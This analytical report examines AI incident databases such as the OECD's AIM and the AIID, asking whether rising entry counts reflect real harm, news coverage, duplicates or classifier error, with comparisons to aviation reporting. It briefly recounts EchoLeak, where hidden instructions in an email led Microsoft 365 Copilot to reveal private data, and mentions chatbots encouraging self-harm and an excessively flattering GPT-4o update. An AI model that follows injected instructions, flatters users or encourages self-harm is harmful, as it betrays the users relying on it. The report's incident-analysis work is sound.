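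Courts can confirm a false citation more easily because the evidence is in their own files. This may be one reason legal errors make up so many of the entries. Atherton's grouping of the May to July batch has 19 entries for errors in court filings and other formal records, compared with 11 for chatbots and self-harm, violence or other interpersonal risks. A tally of confirmed cases would therefore overrepresent the harms that are easiest to prove.

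Confirmed cases are the best evidence that harm from AI is real, but showing that the harm is growing would require counting them every year by the same rules. Even that count would lag, since a court may rule this year on an event from several years ago.

### More harm, or more dangerous AI?

The spread of AI is a better reason than the counts to think that total harm is rising. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* states that general-purpose AI systems are "causing more real-world harms" as adoption grows. In *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper for the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane expected greater use of AI to bring more incidents, with larger effects.

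If use doubles, total harm rises unless the harm rate falls by at least half. A fall that large is possible. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives driverless cars as an example of a technology that is spreading while becoming safer per mile. Whether their total harm rises depends on which change is faster. For AI as a whole, it would be surprising if the harm rate had fallen as fast as use has grown, especially since new kinds of fraud and abuse have appeared. Total harm has probably risen since 2022, though perhaps by much less or much more than 3.5-fold.

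The growth in entries gives almost no support to the separate claim that AI is becoming more dangerous per use. That claim is probably true for some types of harm and not others. A better driving system should hit fewer cyclists, but a better voice generator makes a fake kidnapping call more convincing. MIT's tracker fits this pattern. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of AIID incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. But these are shares of a growing total. There were 55% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, so the share due to weak systems would have had to shrink by more than a third that year for the number of such incidents to fall.

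## The case that counts follow news coverage and wider use

Since 2022, people have used AI far more and journalists have written about it far more. This could explain the steep rise in incident counts even if the average use of AI is no more harmful than before. Atherton, who has no doubt that AI does real harm, accepts that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

More news coverage could raise incident counts without any increase in harm, but explaining the rise by wider use means accepting that total harm has grown.

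### Incidents as a share of AI news

The main evidence for this view comes from the OECD. The OECD writes on its monitor page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The OECD (2026) reported a stable share in a January 2026 talk at the AI conference AAAI, perhaps because the two statements cover different periods. Both statements are consistent with the OECD's description of the increase as exponential, since a stable share of a rapidly growing total grows just as rapidly.

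The measure is a simple fraction:

**share = AIM entries ÷ news events with an AI tag**

A news event here is one of Event Registry's clusters, so a product launch with 400 articles and a local scam with three each count as one event. The OECD puts the number of AI news events at about 1,000 a day. AIM entries averaged 324 a month in 2025, or close to 11 a day, which is about 1% of AI news events. The average in 2022 was 92 a month. For the share to have stayed level, the number of AI news events would also have had to rise about 3.5-fold, from roughly 280 a day to 1,000. That is plausible, since the period began before ChatGPT existed.

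The share is less sensitive than the raw count to changes in news coverage and terminology. If Event Registry adds a thousand newspapers, or journalists start calling ordinary software "AI", the numerator and denominator both grow, and much of the effect cancels out.

The argument based on the share of AI news that covers harm assumes that AI news grows roughly in step with AI use. If each use were becoming more harmful, that share would then rise. It has not, so harm per use has probably not risen much, and growth in coverage and use is enough to explain the counts.

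But using a share does not cancel out changes in AIM's own software. The language models AIM adopted in November 2024 determine the numerator, while Event Registry's tags determine the denominator. If the new models are stricter than the old network was, the share would fall even if the news stayed the same. The OECD's relabelling of older entries can only partly correct this.

### What the 14 themes show

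In its February 2026 working paper, the OECD tracks each of 14 themes as a share of the coverage in AIM's data. Some themes take up a growing share, some a shrinking one, and others are intermittent.

According to a secondary summary of the paper, autonomous vehicles fell from nearly 18% of entries in 2022 to under 8% in 2025. The summary also puts synthetic media, such as deepfakes, above 14% and lists health as declining. The smaller share for vehicles doesn't show that roads became safer, because total entries grew from 92 to 324 a month. Vehicle entries therefore rose by about half, from about 17 a month (18% of 92) to about 26 (8% of 324).

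Because total entries grew 3.5-fold, the number of entries for any theme fell only if its share dropped by more than about 72%, for example from 10% to below 2.8%. Unless health's share fell that steeply, AIM recorded more health entries in 2025 than in 2022. Even a fall in the number of health entries would not prove that AI harmed fewer patients.

Shares also add up to 100%, so a surge in one theme lowers the shares of the others. Suppose AIM gains 100 entries in a month, 18 of them about vehicles. The next month is the same, except that an election brings 50 extra entries about deepfakes. The vehicle share falls from 18% to 12%, even though the number of vehicle entries hasn't changed.

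The intermittent themes are the paper's best evidence for the attention argument. A technology in daily use should fail at a fairly steady rate, so a theme that keeps disappearing and returning is probably following events such as elections, wars or product launches. But these events can also cause harm. An election gives people a reason to make deepfakes and reporters a reason to look for them, so some of the surge may be real, though the theme shares cannot show how much.

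### How the news cycle shapes the record

The AIID covers a longer period, and its subjects have changed several times. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped the database's news reports from 1996 to 2024 by subject. The few reports from 2015 and 2016 were mostly about robots, self-driving cars and racist or sexist search results. By 2019 coverage had shifted to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports up to January 2022 included many on biased algorithms in education, law and health care. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 2023 had many more reports about it, other chatbots, deepfakes and image generators.

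Reports about robots fell sharply after 2018, while those about self-driving cars kept growing. Chen and colleagues suggest that journalists' focus shifted. This is the more plausible explanation, because factories kept using robots and a sudden improvement in robot safety seems unlikely. The increase in reports after ChatGPT's release is harder to interpret because media attention and AI use rose sharply at the same time.

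The study also found that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which it attributes to limited data collection rather than a fall in incidents. That undercount makes any growth measured from 2022 look steeper, including the eightfold rise in malicious use that Booth reported in TIME. The editors may have filled some of the gap since, but a comparison starting in 2021 or 2023 would be safer.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden after the launch of ChatGPT, cites earlier research that found similar bursts in AI journalism more generally, with "spikes" around major breakthroughs and policy debates. It also cites findings that US coverage paid more attention to business and technological development, while British and Australian coverage concentrated on regulation and security. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies with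 country and politics. The same failure could therefore be more likely to become a news story, and then an incident entry, in one country than in another.

A clear example of a spike in AIM came in early December 2026. Twenty of the newest entries on the OECD's site were dated 4 or 5 December, and six of them concerned fears that AI could break encryption. The US National Security Agency had warned that discoveries made with AI threatened a widely used encryption standard. Separate entries covered Google and Mozilla dropping that standard, regulators urging banks to upgrade their systems, a $10 million fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and security weaknesses at AI companies. The other two both described a fall in the price of Bitcoin.

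AIM classified all six as hazards, and none reported that anyone had used AI to break encryption. The warning may well be important, but nearly a third of the 20 entries came from this one continuing story, and that number depended on how many institutions reacted to it. Hazards made up 12 of the 20 entries, compared with 6 of 17 in an earlier batch dated 1 December on the OECD's site. These samples are far too small to show a trend, but they show how quickly one subject can change the share of hazards.

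Attention to a harm can add entries about people looking for it, as well as entries about the harm itself. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with US users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were about individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests in which the testers had drawn harmful replies from a chatbot, and three were composite narratives, including one based on a warning from the American Psychological Association.

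Individual cases therefore rose from two to six, half as fast as the entries. The other six entries contain useful information, and a safety test may prevent a death, but these entries exist because researchers, companies and professional bodies had started paying attention to the problem. Publicity may also have helped bring some of the individual cases to light, since a family that reads about one lawsuit may look again at a relative's chat history.

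### What a falling share leaves open

The weak point in the argument from the share is its assumption that AI news grows as fast as AI use. AI news also includes product launches, investment, chip exports, share prices and new laws. An investment boom can produce thousands of stories without anyone using AI more. The table gives a made-up example in which the press reports the same proportion of harmful events throughout.

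| Situation | AI news events | Use (start = 100) | Harm per use (start = 100) | Reported incidents | Share of AI news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 3% |
| Use and news both double | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 3% |
| Use doubles, news triples | 3,000 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 2% |
| Use doubles, news triples, each use is 50% more harmful | 3,000 | 200 | 150 | 90 | 3% |

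In the third row, the share falls although harm has doubled. In the last row, the share is the same as at the start, although harm has tripled and AI has become more dangerous. A stable or falling share means that harm stories have not grown faster than the rest of AI news. It is weak evidence about total harm, and it helps in judging harm per use only if there is separate evidence that news and use have grown together.

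The numerator also includes corporate news. AIM's entries from early December include Tesla's aim of worldwide autonomous driving by 2027 and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. The OECD's list for 1 December includes a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit and a stress test by the credit-rating agency Fitch. All four were classified as hazards, though no harm had occurred. A share that includes hazards therefore partly measures how readily a language model labels a new product as potentially harmful. A share based only on incidents would be a better test, but it would still have the wrong denominator for measuring risk.

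News outlets may also stop covering failures that have become familiar. Even local papers may not report a robotaxi blocking a fire engine after dozens of similar cases, though the first is a national story. If coverage becomes less likely as a failure becomes routine, both the count and the share will understate the growth in harm. The decline in robot stories could be an example, since editors who have run several articles about factory accidents may see little reason to run another.

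Some harm is not very newsworthy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children from AIM, the AIID and a third public repository, AIAAIC. It warns that collecting incidents from such sources favours "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events". A pupil gradually learning less because a chatbot does the homework does not fit that description until someone sues. AIM's entries for 1 December include a lawsuit by parents from eight US states, who allege that Google's Gemini is eroding critical thinking in schools. If they are right, the harm built up over many school days, but the entry has the date of the news about the lawsuit.

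*Setting the AI Agenda* describes an earlier study which found that the extent and focus of media attention were directly related to how far AI had spread in different parts of society. If so, news coverage is partly a sign of use. This helps the argument from the share, because it gives some reason to think that AI news and AI use move together. It also makes a rise in the counts harder to dismiss as media excitement, because more use probably means more harm.

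A more direct approach is to estimate how many incidents attention would predict and see what is left. Abraham and colleagues tried this for deepfakes, using Google searches for the word "deepfake" as a measure of attention. To estimate how widely the technology was available, they used the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that programmers had given to eight major open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They reduced the weight of older stars by half every 24 months. In outline, their model is:

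**log(expected incidents) = log(estimated availability) + a + b × search interest**

Here *a* sets the general level and *b* measures how strongly incidents rise and fall with searches. Abraham and colleagues then looked for lasting changes in the level of risk after adjusting for attention. For deepfakes, they found a shift that did not reverse, unlike the repeated rises and falls for driverless cars. This is evidence that publicity alone does not explain the growth in deepfake incidents.

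The adjustment could be wrong in either direction. Deepfake fraud leads people to search for "deepfake", so correcting for searches may remove some real harm along with the publicity and make the remaining shift too small. The measure of availability could make the shift look too large. It relies on GitHub stars, which reflect the interests of programmers, but many scammers probably use commercial tools that need no programming. If the use of those tools grew faster than the number of stars, some of the apparent rise in risk per use is just wider use. Abraham and colleagues consider such models inadequate for judging risk without experts to interpret them.

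For driverless cars, they did not adjust for media attention, because they judged that the bursts of coverage after a fatal crash are too brief to bias the record systematically. They could also check the news-based count against the collision reports that companies testing driverless cars in California must file, whether or not the collisions make the news.

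## The case for studying incidents singly instead of counting them

Whether the counts track harm or news coverage matters less to people who use incident records to prevent repeat failures. An engineer who learns from the AIID that Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light can test for that error. On this view, a record's value depends on what people can learn from it, and the number of records matters little.

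### The founding purpose of the AIID

McGregor (2020) introduced the AIID in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* because companies "repeatedly make the same mistakes" with AI. Users would consult the database to find out "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system".

One well-described incident can be enough to alert someone to a risk. A product manager planning video recommendations for children, for instance, would find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos. A risk officer about to launch automatic translation on a social network would find that software had translated a user's "good morning" post as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. An engineer working on driverless cars would read that a woman in China was shamed for jaywalking after a camera system detected her photograph on the side of a bus, and would add pictures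 of people to the car's safety tests.

McGregor also wanted researchers to track incidents "at the population level", for example to see how the rate of incidents involving policing changes over time. But counting was apparently a smaller part of the plan. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who takes responsibility after AI harms, lists only product managers, risk officers and engineers as the database's primary users.

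Paeth and colleagues say the goal is to make similar incidents less likely, and argue that a collection is only as useful for this as its metadata, the labels readers use to find relevant cases. One of the AIID's labelling schemes records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault caused the failure, and marks each cause as known or possible. In 2024, only 188 of more than 750 incidents had these labels, so an engineer searching by cause would have missed about three quarters of the collection.

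### Aviation's voluntary reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilot and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines (NASA, 2021).

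The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded in 1975 with a programme that waived punishment for people who reported incidents. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper about the programme, people in aviation were uneasy about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, an independent research organisation, to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

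Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use the ASRS to describe unsafe events and hazardous situations in their own words. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event into one record, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.

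In return, the FAA will not fine reporters or suspend their licences for an accidental breach of the rules if they report it within 10 days and have no other violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence do not qualify. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, another paper on the system, says of its aim, "There is no substitute for knowing why a system failed". Protecting reporters matters because the person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who made the mistake.

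Near misses are useful to study because they show what someone did right. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of engine failures, where studying the flights on which pilots reacted in time might improve training for other pilots.

Many of the resulting fixes are small. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. The airport did not need to know how many pilots had been confused to make that decision. By the end of 2023, the ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

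The number of ASRS reports is a very poor measure of danger. It rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, while flying became far safer. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The FAA warns that ASRS information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", because some people have never heard of the system and others have less reason to use it, but it considers the same information potentially very effective for finding hazards. NASA attaches a similar caution to a set of 50 drone reports, according to Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*.

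### Two studies of AI incidents

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* applies this approach to AI incidents involving children. Of its 1,331 cases, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. For each case, the researchers recorded the harm to the child, any wider harm to society and the failure that led most directly to the harm. After a pilot round, two researchers independently coded every remaining case, then settled their disagreements.

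Coders traced the harm in 779 cases, or 59%, mainly to how people had designed, deployed or supervised the product. Another 297 involved misuse, and only 196 were mainly technical failures of the model. Testing a model in isolation would probably have missed most of these problems. The exact split is less certain, because the coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions.

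Three cases that the study follows in detail are more instructive than the totals:

- In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no setting on their own accounts could have protected them. The study recommends that image tools verify the consent of the people they depict.
- A 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Each message could have passed a safety check on its own, so the study recommends evaluating whole conversations.
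- At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The image error was ordinary. It became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

Each remedy would make sense even if its case were the only one on record, yet the study uses totals to support its policy priorities. It justifies consent checks partly by the 447 cases of sexualisation and sexual exploitation, a third of the collection, although it cautions elsewhere that such figures measure public reporting, not how common a harm is. The Almendralejo case is a better argument for these checks.

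Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract from 9,705 articles the steps that companies, courts and others reportedly took in response to the failures. It found at least one such step in about 6,900 of the articles. The researchers started with a list of risk controls that MIT had compiled from 13 published frameworks, but many responses did not fit it well, so they added nine types. These cover product restrictions, legal action, financial remedies, denial, investigations of the incident, and training and support, and they account for about 40% of all the labels. One example of these added types is the order that Air Canada compensate a passenger over a refund policy its chatbot had invented.

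A second language model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and judged 87% of the statements faithful. Most of the unfaithful ones left out a hedge or an attribution, which can make a company's claim about its own conduct look like an established fact.

A company could use this taxonomy to plan for lawsuits or a forced withdrawal of its product. The taxonomy is less useful for preventing the next failure, because the researchers did not test whether any response worked, or even whether it took place. Companies also rarely publicise internal repairs such as retraining a model, so the labels probably overstate the share of lawsuits and fines. By contrast, airports and the FAA often reply to ASRS alerts by explaining what they found and what they will change.

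### What news reports leave out

Both studies depend on what journalists could find out. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out what an investigator would need. They focus on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. They look for causes in the system's design, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it handled the task.

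| Record | What it should contain | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with times | The chain of events and the step at which the task went wrong |
| System records | Exact version, settings and a log of changes | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Tool records | Tools and versions, permissions and error messages | Whether the fault lay outside the model |

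Ezell and colleagues point out that the AIID and AIM lack all three. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public accounts do not explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden text from the user's own request, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. These faults could need different fixes, and outsiders cannot tell which one occurred or whether the patch was adequate.

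Missing technical details can also make different failures look alike. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of car crashes often lack the details needed to tell their causes apart, so a crash caused by sudden braking and one caused by a misread sign may get the same labels. Counted together, they would look like a single growing problem, although fixing the braking fault would not prevent the car from misreading signs.

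Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. It had agreements with some customers to store nothing. If a harm takes several months to come to light, logs kept for only 30 days may already be gone.

Even full access to the records may not reveal an incident's cause. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records but could say only that several changes, each of which had seemed to be an improvement, might together have caused the problem. A model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its answer. Both are reasons to be cautious about causes, but Paeth and colleagues argue that similar uncertainty has not stopped aviation from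 investigating its incidents.

Access to evidence is the harder problem, because developers hold most of it and have little incentive to publish it. As of 2025, there was also no secure channel for sharing it. New legal duties to report causes may help, though a report to a regulator will not necessarily reach the engineers at other companies who could learn from it.

### Ranking risks on a limited budget

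A regulator with money for only one inquiry this year might have to choose between robotaxis and medical AI scribes. A good case study of each would explain how that technology fails, but not which one hurts more people or which problem is growing. Vivid cases could also draw money away from larger but less dramatic problems. Even showing that learning from incidents works requires a measure, and McGregor's evidence from aviation is the fall in deaths per passenger mile.

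Supporters of the case-based approach can reply that incident totals are a bad measure of risk, even though regulators need one. An agency that ranked risks by the number of entries would be ranking them partly by press coverage. Individual cases already help regulators judge how severe a harm can be and whether a remedy exists. Some remedies, like repainting an "X", are so cheap that how often the harm occurs hardly matters to the decision.

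A single case can also show a regulator what to count. After one pilot reported that an aircraft's wings had oscillated following light turbulence, the FAA looked for similar events and found about 40, according to a NASA (2021) presentation. The aircraft had winglets, small fins at the wingtips, added after it left the factory. The search led to a formal risk analysis.

This reply is convincing for remedies that take little time or money, but much less so for those that take a lot. For example, a regulator might consider whether doctors should spend an extra minute checking every note that an AI scribe writes. That would take about 16,700 hours for a million notes. If one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the checks could catch 1,000 errors, or about one every 17 hours. If only one in a million does, they could catch a single error in all 16,700 hours. The false claim of drug use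 in an Australian patient's record shows that scribes can make serious mistakes, but it is compatible with either rate.

Finding the rate takes a separate effort, which has proved difficult even in aviation. NASA surveyed pilots over four years about their flying hours and the safety events they had experienced, to calculate how often such events occurred. Reviewers for the National Academies found that a substantial share of the answers were implausibly high and that many pilots had apparently rounded their flying hours. The reviewers suggested that NASA could have reduced the rounding by asking pilots to check their logbooks.

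## Whether one database entry is one event

Researchers need a count of harmful events to work out how often a harm occurs, but a database entry doesn't always correspond to one event. Mengesha and colleagues measured the difference when they searched for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers merged duplicates and removed composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

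### From 77 entries to three cases

The researchers first used AIM's filters to select US entries that involved chatbots or content generation and resulted in death, physical injury or psychological harm. Most matches were reports of people who had harmed themselves or of the lawsuits that followed, or general articles about chatbots giving dangerous answers. Because of AIM's four-day window, each stage of a lawsuit can become a new entry.

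The table adds the results of their AIID search.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM matching entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| AIM individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AIID matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| AIID estimated harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | about 5,000–55,000 |

Duplicates and composite narratives distort the trend because they inflated the count by a growing proportion, from eight AIM entries per case to about 26. Inflation by the same proportion every year would have had little effect on the trend. The 9.6-fold rise in entries combines a threefold rise in cases with a 3.2-fold rise in entries per case.

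Even the threefold rise in cases is uncertain, because it is based on only four cases in AIM. If four cases were split at random between two equally dangerous years, at least three would fall in the second year about 31% of the time. The software that Mengesha and colleagues wrote for such searches has a rule against reporting a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, and the AIID has only two for 2024.

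AIM is many times larger than the AIID but yielded half as many individual cases for 2025. This may be partly because the AIID's six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as physical self-harm. A wrong harm label in AIM could also have excluded a case at the start.

Chatbots and self-harm are probably close to a worst case for AIM, since the subject attracts many lawsuits and much general commentary. If only three in 77 of AIM's 9,218 incidents were distinct events, the monitor would contain about 360 distinct events. That is hard to believe, because the AIID's editors had collected 1,460 by hand from much the same news. Other subjects, such as hospital or power-grid incidents, need their own checks.

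### One entry, many harms

A single entry can also cover many harms. Two of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025 account for almost all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. One concerns OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerns an assessment of several platforms' chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms.

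A language model gave each entry a low and a high estimate, and the software added these up to produce the range. By default the model is given only an entry's title, its description and the names of the parties, so it had little information on which to base its estimates. An analyst who leaves out the two large entries will count only a handful of harms, while one who keeps them may report 100,000. Either choice is defensible if the analyst explains it, since the first counts people whose cases are individually known and the second attempts to estimate harm across a whole population of users.

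The growth factor in the last row of the table is not a valid measure of anything, because it compares a year without such a statement from OpenAI with a year that had one. Mengesha and colleagues used data on chatbot use instead of news, and estimate that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it increased by a factor of only about 1.7.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in finance. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for AI-assisted cyberattacks that had led to data breaches at large financial firms. They found one entry for the year to October 2024, which covered one breach, and two for the following year, which together covered an estimated 11 to 42 breaches. The number of entries doubled while the estimated number of breaches rose at least elevenfold.

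MIT's tracker sorts incidents into 13 categories of harm, and a fake video that loses someone money and damages their reputation may appear under more than one. Adding up the category counts therefore gives a total larger than the number of incidents. The tracker also rates each incident separately, so it does not capture harm that builds up over many events, such as the gradual loss of jobs.

Regulators' files also contain duplicates. NHTSA warns that its crash data can include several reports of one crash, because more than one company may have to report it and companies file again when they learn more.

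### Why AIM had 600 entries on workers and the AIID 57

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both databases for harm to workers in August 2024 and ended up with 600 entries from AIM and 57 from the AIID. Most of this roughly tenfold difference could come from how Ledford obtained the two sets, rather than from differences in how much harm the databases cover.

For AIM, Ledford used the website's filters to select US entries from January 2023 onwards that listed workers among the people affected. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford searched the text of all its news reports for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". This produced 126 incidents. Ledford reviewed them and kept only the 57 in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk in the workplace. The rest included speculation about the future, personnel changes at AI companies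 and most deepfakes.

AIM's 600 entries did not go through a comparable check. The monitor marked 35% of them as "future threats", a label from its earlier software. Excluding those leaves about 390, and the ratio of AIM entries to AIID incidents falls from more than 10:1 to about 7:1. Ledford rejected more than half of the AIID incidents that the keyword search found. If a careful reading removed a similar share of the remaining AIM entries, the ratio would fall to about 3:1, before merging duplicates.

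Future threats made up an even larger share of the worker entries in some high-risk industries. The share was 69% in health care and 57% in finance, compared with 28% in AIM's category for mobility and autonomous vehicles. Most of the health-care entries were therefore predictions rather than records of harm to workers such as nurses or technicians.

AIM's current software separates hazards from incidents, but some entries labelled as hazards still do not correspond to any event. The OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) is an entry about a speech. According to its machine-written explanation, the speech qualifies as a hazard because AI could credibly cause harm if governments do not regulate it. On that reasoning, almost any warning about AI would qualify, although the OECD's definition requires an event.

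The explanation also mentions a separate category, "Complementary Information", for responses to past incidents and updates about them. If the models used this category consistently, it would keep many lawsuits and rulings out of the count. The 77 chatbot entries suggest that many were still counted.

These differences also help explain why AIM has about six times as many incidents as the AIID, even when AIM's hazards are excluded. AIM's total is raised by automated collection, duplicates and composite narratives, and the AIID's is lowered because it groups similar events. AIM also had about six times as many entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but the extra entries contained no extra cases.

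### False entries grow with the news

Some entries are not incidents at all, but events that a classifier accepted by mistake. Suppose again that a day's 1,000 news events include ten real incidents, and that AIM's classifier finds nine of them and wrongly accepts 1% of the other events. About half of the day's 19 entries are then false. The number of false entries grows with the amount of AI news, so it can rise even when the number of incidents does not.

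| Situation | AI news events | Real incidents | Correct entries | False entries | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| News triples, incidents unchanged | 3,000 | 10 | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Incidents triple, news unchanged | 1,000 | 30 | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Both triple | 3,000 | 30 | 27 | 30 | 57 |

The count roughly doubles both in the second row, where nothing has become more harmful, and in the third, where incidents have tripled. Someone who saw only the totals, 39 and 37, could not tell the two cases apart. In the last row, where incidents and news grow together, the count correctly triples, even though about half of the entries are still wrong. False entries therefore distort growth only when AI news and AI incidents grow at different rates.

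With known error rates, it would be possible to work backwards from the entries to the incidents:

**real incidents = (entries − false-positive rate × news events) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)**

With 18.9 entries (the unrounded total), a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives the correct answer of ten incidents. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. At 0.5%, the formula would give 15.5 incidents, and at 1.5%, it would give 4.4. Without official error rates for AIM's current classifier, nobody outside the OECD can make this correction.

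AIM's 2025 entries amounted to only about 1.1% of AI news events, so its false-positive rate could not have been much higher than that, even if every entry had been false. The true rate was presumably well below that, so the example of the invented classifier is too pessimistic. But a rate of just 0.5% would still have made nearly half of the entries false.

### How well models and people agree

One way to test a classifier is to have people label the same entries and see how often they agree with it. Simple agreement can be misleading when most entries do not match, because two raters who both answer "no" nearly every time will agree on most of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

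**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if two people each read 100 entries and mark ten at random as matches, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100. If they actually agree on 92, kappa is only (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

Mengesha and colleagues ran this test on their search software for two subjects: injuries or damage involving driverless cars, and harmful chatbot conversations. Raters decided whether each entry concerned the right subject and the right kind of harm, and an entry counted as a full match if it met both. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of human raters and between the model and each human.

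| Decision | Cars: two humans | Cars: model and human | Chatbots: two humans | Chatbots: model and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the overall decision, the model agreed with the human raters slightly more than they agreed with each other. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only three people rated the car entries and four the chatbot entries, and the researchers ran only one model, once. They call the exercise a sanity check. The model and one person rating the chatbot entries had a kappa of exactly 1, meaning perfect agreement. No other pair reached this, and the researchers suspect that the rater may have seen the model's answers.

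The model did worst at judging whether a driverless car had caused the relevant kind of harm, with a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.80 between humans. The OECD's distinction between an incident and a hazard depends on a similar judgement.

The test also does not measure AIM's false-positive rate. It evaluated software that matches entries to a research question, not the models that decide what enters AIM. The sample deliberately mixed full matches, partial matches and non-matches, whereas non-matches vastly outnumber the rest in a whole database. The same poor summary can mislead both the model and the human raters, so their agreement does not establish accuracy. A high kappa also would not show that the software can recognise when two entries describe the same event.

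The test used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Current models would probably do better, and repeating the test with several of them and more human raters would be fairly cheap. MIT similarly claims that its own tracker's model agrees with the consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT had not yet published the supporting study when it posted that claim, and it expects some incidents to remain misclassified.

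### When the past changes

Before the OECD changed AIM's method in November 2024, AIM's counts for past years were very different from those the OECD now publishes. A chart in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) shows fewer than 100 incidents at each point from January 2016 until February 2023, when a climb to more than 600 began. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) used AIM data up to October 2024 and reported about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024.

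*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIM's annual total rose by about 4,000 in 2024, an increase of 104%. This implies roughly 3,850 entries for 2023 and 7,850 for 2024, or about 650 a month in 2024. The OECD's 2026 working paper gives an average of 324 a month for 2025. Joining the two series would make AI incidents and hazards appear to have halved in a year.

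The change of method is a much better explanation. The annual totals from Zeng and colleagues for 2023 and 2024 and the OECD's later figures for 2022 and 2025 add up to about 16,700 entries. But in 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found only 14,530 entries in the whole monitor, across all years. So at least 2,000 of the older entries must have disappeared, probably because the new models reclassified them as unrelated or merged them with others.

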